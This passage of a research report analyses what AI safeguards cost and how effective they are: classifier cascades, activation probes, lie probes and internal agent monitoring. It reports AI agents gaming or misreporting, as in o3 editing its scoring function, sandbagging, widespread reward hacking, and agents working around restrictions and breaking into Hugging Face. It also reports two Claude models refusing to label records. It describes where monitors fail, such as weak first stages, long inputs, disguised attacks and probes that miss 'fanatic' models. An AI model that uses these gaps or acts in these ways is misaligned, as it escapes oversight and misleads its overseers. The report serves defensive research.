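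The rules caught almost nine tenths of what the first judge missed, while the second judge caught only half, even though the rules were less accurate than the second judge on their own. Improving a measure's own score did not always help. An extra pack of rules cut the rule set's misses by about a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

The test did not include an attacker who adapts to the checks, but a scheming model might look for actions that both the rules and the judge would miss. The rules also missed 53 percent of the dangerous actions in a set from areas they were not written for. A different kind of check is therefore a good second purchase only if it works on the developer's own tasks.

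Overlap can be particularly severe among cheap training methods. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. They judged that the techniques easiest to add to ordinary training share almost all of their weaknesses, including training on people's ratings of a model's answers, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. All three could fail, for example, if a model learned early in training to pretend to be aligned. The analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory, but it gives a reason not to spend a whole budget on variations of the cheapest method. In their example, ten measures that each fail 10 percent of the time all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and 10 percent of the time if they are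 perfectly correlated.

One remedy is to recalculate every ratio after each purchase. Chiu, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Designing an optimal HIV programme for South Africa*, did this for 16 health measures. They added the most cost-effective measure to the existing program, reran their model of the epidemic, and repeated the process. For measures with a net cost, the cost per year of life saved was on average 437 percent higher than in the ordinary ranking, because measures added earlier had already saved some of the same years of life. Most measures kept roughly the same rank, but one media campaign fell from third to seventh.

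Recalculating the ratios after each purchase corrects for overlap between measures, but not for the fact that each measure must be bought whole. In the worked example with independent failures, once the developer has bought A, C removes 1 point of risk per unit of cost and B removes 0.75. The developer would still choose C and miss the better package.

### Plans with parts that work alone

A single measure can also depend on several steps that must all work. A monitor, for example, stops no sabotage if nobody reads its alerts. Suppose it flags 90 percent of sabotage attempts, and staff open 80 percent of those alerts in time and recognize the sabotage in 80 percent of the alerts they open. Together, these steps stop 58 percent of attempts. Improving the monitor until it flags 99 percent would raise this to only 63 percent.

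Now suppose a developer has three measures that each stop 58 percent of attempts on their own. If their failures are independent, together they stop more than 90 percent, and if one proves useless, the other two still stop over 80 percent. Overlap reduces this advantage, but even if the measures overlap completely, together they stop as many attempts as the best one does alone.

This kind of robustness is valuable because nobody knows in advance which measures will work. Researchers at Anthropic doubt that anyone will soon understand misalignment well enough to predict reliably whether a particular attempt to align a model will succeed. But measures that look separate can depend on each other. For example, a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought is much less useful if the model has learned in training to hide its reasons.

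### What stands in for risk reduction

The method's main weakness is its numerator, the risk a measure removes. Companies can track the compute and hours a measure takes, but nobody has observed enough AI catastrophes to compare how often they happen with and without it. Large expert surveys have not filled this gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on which risks are most serious and who should deal with them, but the experts were not asked which measures work or how hard each risk is to reduce. Experts did rate the effectiveness of individual measures for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), but their ratings are opinions, not measurements of risk removed.

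Researchers can usually measure only one of the factors that determine how much risk a safeguard removes. For a monitor, the risk removed is roughly the share of total risk that arises in the work it covers, times the share of harmful actions it catches there, times the chance that people respond in time. If those figures are 40, 70 and 80 percent, the monitor removes about 22 percent of the total risk. An experiment typically measures only the second figure, the share of harmful actions caught.

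The main proxies, and their most important gaps, are:

- For classifiers and monitors, the share of harmful cases caught at a fixed rate of false alarms. The test cases may be easier to spot than the work of a capable scheming model.
- For checks and corrections before output takes effect, how often a model instructed to cause harm succeeds, and how much useful work survives. The result depends on how good the simulated attacker is.
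- For readable reasoning, how well an observer can predict or detect what a model does from what it writes. A model may stop being readable when it has something to hide.
- For tests before release, how often they detect a flaw that researchers have planted. Real flaws may look different, and a failed test removes risk only if the company acts on it.
- For changes to training, how much less often the model cheats or deceives in tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better there than elsewhere.

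Rough estimates are sometimes enough to make a choice. In the worked example, A and B are the better package as long as B catches more than 30 percent of what A misses. A developer that is confident of this doesn't need to find out whether the true figure is 45 or 60 percent.

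## Cheap classifiers that screen everything and pass on the suspicious cases

The usual way to screen an AI model's conversations is to have a second model read them, which takes extra compute for every word. An activation probe avoids most of that compute by reusing calculations the first model has already made. It is less accurate than a good second model, but it takes so little compute that a developer can run it on every conversation and use the second model only on the few that look suspicious.

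### How an activation probe works

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token passes through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers called activations. The model normally discards the activations after using them, but they contain a lot of information about the text, such as its topic.

To build a probe, a developer collects conversations labelled harmful or harmless, runs the model on them, and looks for a weighted sum of the activations that is high for the harmful ones and low for the rest. The formula is

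p = σ(W·ψ + b)

ψ is the list of activations at one token, W is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. W·ψ means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Adding b gives the score, which the function σ turns into p, a number between 0 and 1. A score of −3 becomes 0.05, a score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of 3 becomes 0.95. Suppose there are only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 2, and b is −1. The score is 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5, so p is 0.82.

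*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Anthropic built to catch requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe combines activations from every layer of the model, which worked better than using only some layers.

The first change smooths the scores. A single alarming word in a harmless conversation can produce a high score, so during training they average the score over the latest 16 tokens:

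z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 10 and the 15 before it each score −3, the average is about −2.2 and p stays near 0.1. If every token scores 2, the average is 2 and p is 0.88. The deployed probe instead uses a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight, because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

The other change is to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The probe must judge an answer while the model is still writing it, but each training label applies to a whole conversation. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless words and only one of them turn harmful. Ordinary training would push p toward 0.5 throughout the shared beginning, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token by

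wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The sum runs over all the tokens in the conversation, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weighting favors high scores. If a conversation has three tokens with average scores of −4, −2 and 3, their weights are 0.1, 0.7 and 99.2 percent. In a harmful conversation, training therefore concentrates on the passage that looks worst and barely penalizes low scores at the harmless beginning. In a harmless conversation, a high score anywhere gets nearly all the weight, which is appropriate because a single false alarm is enough to cut off the answer.

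### Why it is nearly free

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues illustrate the cost with a model that has 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. A probe on all the layers needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, so it performs

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A small separate model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, at about two per weight, which is about 21,000 times as many.

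The probe takes this little compute only if it runs alongside the model and uses the activations as they appear. A team that has saved only the text would have to run it through the model again to recreate the activations, which takes about as much compute as the original run. The team could still check a sample, since reprocessing 1 percent of the text adds about 1 percent to the compute.

### The cost of a cascade

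Suppose the first stage of a cascade costs C₁ per conversation and the second costs C₂. If the first stage escalates a share f of conversations, the average cost is

C = C₁ + f × C₂

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used this formula to compare designs. They counted only harmless conversations in f, on the assumption that harmful ones are too rare to affect the bill. Dividing by C₂ gives the cost relative to running the second stage on everything:

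C / C₂ = C₁ / C₂ + f

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage model was about one third as expensive as the second and escalated about 10 percent of traffic. The cascade therefore cost 0.333 + 0.10 = 0.433 times as much as running the second model on all traffic. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of that cost, which is the share Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. Escalating fewer cases would have saved little, because the first stage would still have cost 0.333.

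Anthropic then replaced the first stage with a probe that escalated 5.5 percent of traffic. With C₁ close to zero, the relative cost is about 0.055. Dividing 0.433 by 0.055 gives 7.9, which agrees with the roughly eightfold saving Anthropic measured.

Once the first stage is almost free, a developer can choose the escalation rate to fit its budget. A second-stage classifier that would add 25 percent to the cost of serving a model if it ran on every conversation adds 1 percent if it runs on 4 percent of them. The developer can also tolerate many false alarms in the first stage, because each one uses a little compute and nobody is refused an answer.

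A cascade's weakness is that the second stage never checks the cases that the first stage misses. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker might need to fool only the weak first stage. In their tests, however, a cascade could cut the cost more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Some cascades did slightly better than the expensive classifier alone, probably because the first stage removed some cases that the second would have wrongly flagged.

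Anthropic's final system also uses the probe in the second stage. The final score for an escalated conversation is 55 percent the probe's and 45 percent the separate classifier's. The probe's scores were less correlated with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, so the pair combined better, much as the rules and the AI judge did in Yang's test.

### Constitutional Classifiers

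Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on examples that an AI model generates from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content is allowed. According to Anthropic, the first version, from 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. However, it added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the protected model and refused another 0.38 percent of harmless requests.

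Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four later systems. The first has the original separate classifiers for requests and answers. The second uses a single "exchange" classifier that reads each answer together with the request. The others are the two cascades described above. Outside testers tried to break each system for rewards of up to $35,000. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

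| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand attempts | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The compute savings are large and well explained, but not all of them come from cascading. The two-model cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but Anthropic had also switched to a newer second-stage model that needed about a third as much compute as the previous one. The later drop from 27.8 to 3.5 shows the value of the probe.

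The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker. Even if it were no better than the cascade of two models, testers would still have had an almost 50% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between tests. The three later systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the original design, so reading requests and answers together probably helped. The safest conclusion is that the probe made the system about eight times cheaper with no visible loss of protection.

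No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning a single method that obtained detailed answers to all eight questions. Testers in the reward program didn't find one for the cascade of two models either, but experts working outside the program eventually found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result of the 1,736 hours of testing on the final system is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak.

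Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1 percent to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7 percent for the first version. The table's figures imply a similar number, about 0.8 percent (3.5 percent of 23.7 percent). At the invented company that Larsen and Dean describe, safeguard classifiers add 21 percent to the compute needed to serve customers. Cutting that to 1 percent would free 3.8 percent of the company's total compute, almost as much as it uses for safety and other non-capability research.

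### Probes for high-stakes conversations

Probes are much less impressive when they make the final decision. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find conversations that could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The probes used activations from a single layer of Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. An AI model wrote the training examples, and the tests used different material, including medical records and chatbot conversations.

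The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would yield 0.5. The probes did about as well as separate models with 8 to 12 billion weights, using around a millionth of the compute.

A classifier can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold a developer would use. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1 percent of ordinary conversations, their best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55 percent for the best language model. They concluded that probes and most of the separate models were too inaccurate to be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. The probe caught far more when they allowed false alarms on 20 to 40 percent of conversations. Those rates may be acceptable in the first stage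 of a cascade, but the second stage then has to process at least a fifth of the traffic, so screening reduces its workload at most fivefold.

Their own cascade sent the second stage the conversations with probe scores closest to the middle of the ranking, where the probe was least certain. With an 8-billion-parameter model as the second stage, the cascade was as accurate when it escalated 40 percent of the conversations as that model was when used on all of them. But half the test conversations were high-stakes. If only one conversation in a million were harmful, those in the middle of the ranking would be plainly harmless, so a developer would need to escalate the highest-scoring ones instead.

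The most useful result for a small team is that adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used noticeably improved its accuracy. With more such examples, the probes outperformed the 70-billion-weight model that had been given only written instructions. The team could therefore train a probe on artificial examples first, then improve it with real ones as they are labelled. The team would have to check that the probe wasn't relying on superficial cues, since one probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery because it contained the word "emergency".

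### Long inputs to Gemini

Google DeepMind found another weakness while developing probes for its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). A standard probe trained on short requests missed 10 percent of short attacks but 88 percent of those placed inside very long inputs. The long test inputs contained whole codebases, and the ordinary ones among them averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

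The standard probe takes a weighted average over the whole input, giving more weight to tokens that seem important. If all tokens counted equally, 100 suspicious tokens among 900,000 would make up about 0.01 percent of the average. The probe's weighting did not overcome that dilution.

One fix is to use the highest score anywhere in the input, so that harmless text elsewhere cannot dilute it. This can cause false alarms, because a longer input has more chances to produce a high score by accident. As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages.

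| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long inputs flagged | Short attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 3.5% |
| Standard probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 2.4% |
| Highest single scores (one version) | 0.0% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 38.1% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 2.0% |

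Training the standard probe on long inputs worked as well as changing the design, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for inputs of up to a million tokens did not fit in the chips' fast memory, so the team had to build a system to move them in and out. The ten-token design avoided this because it needed only short training examples.

The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so classifiers with similar totals can miss different shares of attacks. The selected probe missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several messages, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14 percent. On a set of automatically disguised attacks, the probe missed 42 percent and Flash missed 21 percent. The probe did better on known jailbreaks, missing 2 percent compared with Flash's 9 percent.

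The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade in which the probe classified the clear positives and clear negatives, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the rest. Sending 8 percent of cases to Flash gave a lower error than using either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide. A cheaper version still did better than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, which implies that it sent around 2 percent of cases to Flash. Google has since added probes to the Gemini products that customers use.

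### What is left to pay for

The largest remaining expense is probably staff time. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues credit three people as the core developers of Anthropic's probe and 15 with the classifiers' infrastructure and monitoring. They found that bugs in the surrounding software could be as useful to an attacker as a weakness in the classifier, so the whole system needed testing. They also recommend regular attacks by human testers, because automated tests can encourage developers to tune a classifier to a limited set of cases.

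These classifiers also need labelled data. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. AI models generated all the prompts from written rules, so the main work was writing the rules and checking the results. A developer needs a new set of data for each danger, because a probe that detects weapons questions will not necessarily detect sabotage.

A probe needs access to the model's activations while the model is running. Customers who use a model through a company's API normally don't have that access. Inside the company, another team probably manages the software that runs the model, and that team has to agree to add the probe and keep it working. The ten worried employees could find that agreement harder to get than the compute. The probe adds almost no delay, and in a cascade only the escalated cases may have to wait for a slower check.

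A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so the developer has to train the probe again for each new model. Training takes little compute, and most of the labelled text can be reused, but someone still has to choose new thresholds, repeat the tests and reconnect the probe to the software that runs the model. Partially retraining a model as a classifier involves similar upkeep and slightly more compute. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a copy of the model, and the resulting classifier did slightly better than a separate one with a 25 percent overhead. They put the retrained classifier's overhead at about 4 percent, but this figure is illustrative because the true one is confidential.

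### Whether probes can detect misalignment

These results all concern user requests, mostly attempts at misuse. The cost formulas apply just as well to misalignment, but the accuracy figures may not. A person who wants help with a weapon has to reveal that somewhere in the text, but sabotage by an agent may look like ordinary code. Developers can also generate thousands of realistic questions about weapons, while they have few real examples of a model scheming.

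Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used lies as a substitute. They assembled 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a statement the model had reason to believe was false, and trained probes to recognize these statements. They then tested the probes on agents secretly instructed to carry out a harmful task alongside their normal work. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probes' scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

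The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of simulated workplaces and 0.980 in another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that read the agents' actions. The difference was larger at a practical setting, with false alarms on 1 percent of innocent steps. At that setting, the best probe for the largest Qwen model (an open-weight model) caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a separate language model did. The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset.

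This is the strongest evidence so far that cheap probes can help with misalignment, but the probes had some advantages in the test. The language models could not see the agent's chain of thought or its secret instructions, whereas those instructions were part of the text that produced the activations the probes read. A probe might therefore have been detecting the instructions, though that cannot be the whole explanation, because the same instructions were present in the steps before the sabotage began, which counted as innocent. But a model that became misaligned in training would have no such instructions to detect.

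Hollinsworth and colleagues partly addressed this problem by testing new probes on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Seven of the models came from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), which found that earlier probes worked poorly on them. The new probes told false denials from honest ones with an AUROC above 0.90 on five of the eight models, and 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 on the other three. The larger dataset and better probe designs may explain the improvement, but the results still varied widely between hidden goals.

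One of the eight models promoted a particular supplier to business customers but behaved normally with free users. When the model denied this goal to business customers, the probe caught 94 percent of the lies at a 2 percent false alarm rate, but it flagged only 2 percent of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not have believed it had the goal in that setting. A probe might therefore find nothing in a test before release but still detect the problem later, when the model acts on its goal.

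A model may also do harm without any sign of deception. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of a small model to respond with hostility to questions about losing weight. One gave only the hostile answer, while the other first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and an aggressive answer protects the user. Probes for deceptive intent flagged the first version 96 to 100 percent of the time, but flagged the second about as often as they flagged the original model, which had not been trained to be hostile.

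Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as complex as a strong cipher. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such triggers. In the experiment, a classifier for hostile language would have caught both versions, and anyone reading the second version's reasoning would have seen the problem. The result is a good reason not to rely only on probes for lying. A developer could also train probes on specific kinds of bad behavior, as Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) does for cheating on tasks, although Goodfire sells such tools.

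False alarms are the more immediate difficulty. Earlier lie probes often flagged harmless fiction and role-play, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). Agents make the problem worse because they take many steps. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent per step, an honest task of 200 steps produces two false alarms on average, and if they occur independently, 87 percent of such tasks produce at least one. People could not investigate that many, so a more accurate check needs to review the cases a misalignment probe flags. OpenAI uses this arrangement for its internal agents, with probes as the lowest layer and an AI reviewer above them, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

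## Monitoring AI agents in training and inside the company

Agents do a lot of work before customers see a new model, first in reinforcement learning and then in the company's own coding and experiments. A monitor can read the records of both. OpenAI has described such a system and given a cost for it, so a developer with a small budget can estimate how much monitoring it can afford.

### How OpenAI's system works

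In March 2026, OpenAI used a single model, GPT-5.4 Thinking at maximum reasoning effort, to monitor coding sessions. The monitor examined the agent's tool use and chain of thought, and sent suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). It reviewed each session within 30 minutes of completion (Ellis, 2026, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*).

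By October, OpenAI was using a cascade with four automated layers and people at the end:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which run on every token the agent produces and escalate anything that might be a concern.
- Layer 1 is a model that reviews the escalated activity.
- Layer 2 is an agent that investigates what the reviewer passes on.
- Layer 3 is a further automated investigation.
- Staff respond to whatever is left.

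OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes the monitoring stages above the probes. Each stage is more sophisticated than the last and uses more compute. The upper stages examine the agent's tool actions, its reasoning where available, and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards.

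The full sequence of actions matters because a single step can be misleading. An agent that deletes a folder may be destroying someone's work or clearing up its own temporary files. A probe might flag both, but a reviewer could usually tell them apart by reading the earlier steps. If the record is unclear, an investigating agent might check who created the folder.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a separate system that connects every research workload running a model and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

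Together, these limits let an agent continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, so staff can interrupt a long attack but can't prevent a single destructive command. The rule that staff must pause the work when they are unsure is more unusual. Most companies under pressure would be tempted to let the work continue until someone proves there is a problem.

### What monitoring has found

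The misbehavior OpenAI had found in its internal coding traffic by March was mostly aimed at completing the assigned task (Ellis). For example, an agent might work around a restriction that blocked its progress. This counts as misalignment, but it is much less worrying than an agent with a hidden goal of its own.

In July, OpenAI found problems with an internal model that were serious enough to take it out of use for further testing. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who called it a "well loved system" and said that removing it slowed the company's own work. The same month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months, though some of these cases may not have been found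 through monitoring.

A list of confirmed cases can't show how many the monitors missed. OpenAI therefore tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits samples of its current internal traffic. The audits are particularly useful because they can find misbehavior that nobody thought to simulate.

A monitor also misses everything it isn't connected to. In March, OpenAI put its monitoring coverage at 99.9 percent for coding agents in standard internal use (Ellis). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later estimated that the system covered roughly 75 to 94 percent of internal agent traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The two figures may not conflict, because METR's covers a wider range of work. METR's estimate also describes the system as it was on July 21, before OpenAI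 finished expanding it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman 2026) reports that outside testing has found weaknesses in such systems as well as gaps in coverage.

### The 20 percent overhead

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covers, though this varies a lot between workloads. The company requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more capable Astra, it extended the requirement to all use with tools after deciding on August 7 that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. Before OpenAI expanded monitoring, partly during a two-week training pause, it had concentrated on internal use and frontier training runs.

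Inference compute here means the compute used to run a model rather than to adjust its weights. If the model's attempts at tasks use half of the compute in a reinforcement learning run, and monitoring them adds 20 percent to that half, the run's total compute rises by only 10 percent.

OpenAI did not disclose how much of its work it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so the share of its total compute that goes to monitoring cannot be calculated. A spokesperson said that customers would not pay for the monitoring. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has said only that OpenAI shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes.

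Since probes use almost no compute, nearly all of the 20 percent must come from the upper layers. OpenAI either escalates a large share of its traffic or uses a lot of compute on each case it escalates. A developer with less money could escalate less traffic and use less compute per case, but it would catch less.

### How much work a small budget can cover

The share of a company's compute that it can monitor is

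share covered = monitoring budget / overhead

If monitoring has an overhead of 20 percent, a budget of 1 percent of all compute covers work that uses 5 percent of all compute. The table also shows how much work systems with lower overhead could cover.

| Monitoring budget, as a share of all compute | Covered at 20% overhead | At 5% overhead | At 1% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.5% | 6% | 30% |
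| 1% | 5% | 20% | All |
| 3% | 15% | 60% | All |

If a company's internal agents use a fifth of its compute, monitoring all of them at OpenAI's overhead would take 4 percent of the company's compute. That is more than the whole safety budget Shlegeris imagines for a careless company. A budget of 3 percent would cover three quarters of the agents' work, 1 percent would cover a quarter, and 0.3 percent would cover 7.5 percent.

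A stricter cascade would stretch the money much further. To take an invented example, a reviewing model might use 30 percent as much compute as the work it reads, and an investigating agent three times as much as the original work. If nearly free probes send 5 percent of the work to the reviewer, and the reviewer sends a fiftieth of that to the investigator, the overhead is

0.05 × 30% + 0.001 × 300% = 1.8%

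Monitoring all the internal agents would then take 0.36 percent of the company's compute, so even a budget of 0.3 percent would cover five sixths of their work. But the probes alone would check 95 percent of that work, and they have been tested far less on sabotage than on requests for weapons.

The other way to save compute is to read a random sample. A team that reviews 7.5 percent of tasks with a monitor that catches 80 percent of misbehavior has a 6 percent chance of catching a single act of sabotage. It does much better against a habit. If an agent misbehaves in the same way in 30 tasks, the chance of catching it at least once is 84 percent:

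1 − (1 − 0.06)³⁰ ≈ 0.84

A developer can also choose the sample with a classifier that costs little to run. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. The classifiers work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. OpenAI designed the method for conversations, but a team could try it on agents' logs. It would suit a team that saved only the text, since computing embeddings doesn't require the original model's activations. Part of the sample should still be random, because a classifier trained on known kinds of misbehavior may never select a new kind.

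### What to cover first

OpenAI started monitoring with internal use and frontier reinforcement learning because those workloads give advanced models access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. A smaller developer could apply the same reasoning more narrowly by first monitoring agents that can change training code, training data, the graders that assign rewards, or safety experiments, since the AI Futures Project ranks tampering with successor models and sabotage of safety research as the first dangers to prevent. Agents that can alter the monitor or its logs belong in the same group.

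Suppose this group accounts for a quarter of the internal agents' compute and 70 percent of the danger. At OpenAI's overhead, a developer could monitor the whole group with 1 percent of the company's compute. Spreading the same budget evenly over all the agents would cover only a quarter of the danger. The 70 percent is a guess, but monitoring only this group is better as long as it poses more danger per unit of compute than the average for all the agents.

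An agent that seems to have harmless permissions may find a way to acquire more, so it would be unwise to monitor only the most sensitive tasks. A budget of 0.3 percent covers 7.5 percent of the agents' work, and a team might spend two thirds of that budget on the most sensitive tasks. If those tasks make up 5 percent of the work, the team could read all of them and about one in 38 of the rest.

Monitoring during training has the further benefit of catching reward hacking before the model learns it. Goodfire tested three leading open models on three sets of agent tasks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of attempts. At those rates, there is no point in alerting people to each case. But the cases often share a cause, such as a broken grader or an impossible task, and fixing one faulty task can prevent thousands of later cheats. The most useful report for a small team would therefore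 be a weekly list of the tasks on which models cheat most.

### How reliable the AI reviewers are

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested several models as reviewers on records that people at METR had already labelled. The records came from agents doing METR's software and research tasks. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, the best reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging, in which a model hides its true abilities. Every reviewer recognized a case in which OpenAI's o3 had changed the scoring function to give itself a passing grade.

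The sandbagging result is weaker evidence than it looks because researchers typically produced those cases by instructing a model to sabotage its task and then removing the instructions from its written reasoning. A model that sabotages work without being told to may leave fewer clues. Researchers could not test two newer Claude models because the models refused to label the records. A developer should check for such refusals before relying on a model as a monitor.

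Whether a 5 percent false alarm rate is acceptable depends on how common the misbehavior is. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives the same study's ratio as 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. A team could tolerate that, since 40 percent of the alerts would be real. But if only one task in 100,000 involved sabotage, a reviewer with a 5 percent false alarm rate and an 80 percent catch rate would raise about 6,250 false alarms for each real catch.

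Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are not yet suitable where a developer must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. A standard correction makes such estimates possible:

true share = (F − a) / (d − a)

A company can estimate the share of tasks that involve misbehavior as (F − a) / (d − a), where F is the share of tasks a reviewer flags, a is the reviewer's false alarm rate and d is its catch rate. If the reviewer flags 9 percent of tasks, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent and a catch rate of 80 percent, about 5.3 percent of the tasks involve misbehavior. The method fails for rare problems. If the true share were 0.1 percent, the reviewer would flag 5.075 percent of tasks, compared with 5 percent if there were no misbehavior, and nobody knows a monitor's false alarm rate precisely enough to notice the difference.

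### From false alarms to staff hours

Even a low false alarm rate creates a lot of work when agents take millions of steps. In *Models watching models*, Olickel (2026) ran a cheap classifier called Jev on 220,297 real tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or editing a file. Jev flagged 3,814 of them (1.73 percent) as dangerous. Olickel found it useful but would not trust it to secure agents.

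At the same rate, a company whose agents make a million tool calls a day would get 17,300 flags a day. At five minutes each, reading them would occupy 180 people full time. The table shows what happens if a reviewing model and then an investigating agent each dismiss 95 percent of the flags they receive. The cases that still reach people are more complicated and take 20 minutes each.

| Who reads the flags | Flags a day for people | Minutes each | Full-time staff |
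|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything the classifier flags | 17,300 | 5 | 180 |
| A model reviews first | 865 | 5 | 9 |
| A model reviews, then an agent investigates | 43 | 20 | 2 |

The three automated stages save staff time but miss some sabotage. If each stage passes on 90 percent of the real sabotage it receives, 73 percent reaches a person. The team should also read some of the dismissed cases, because a reviewing model can make the same mistake repeatedly. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading (Hall and Thompson). Reading twenty dismissed cases a day at 20 minutes each would take most of another person's time.

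Thorough investigation also takes a lot of compute. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had used. It spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, a company spending as much on compute as Anthropic could investigate about a thousand transcripts a day with 0.3 percent of its compute budget. But it could not investigate all its records this way. Anthropic's investigation of cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million transcripts (Goodfire), which would have cost more than $140 billion at $300 each.

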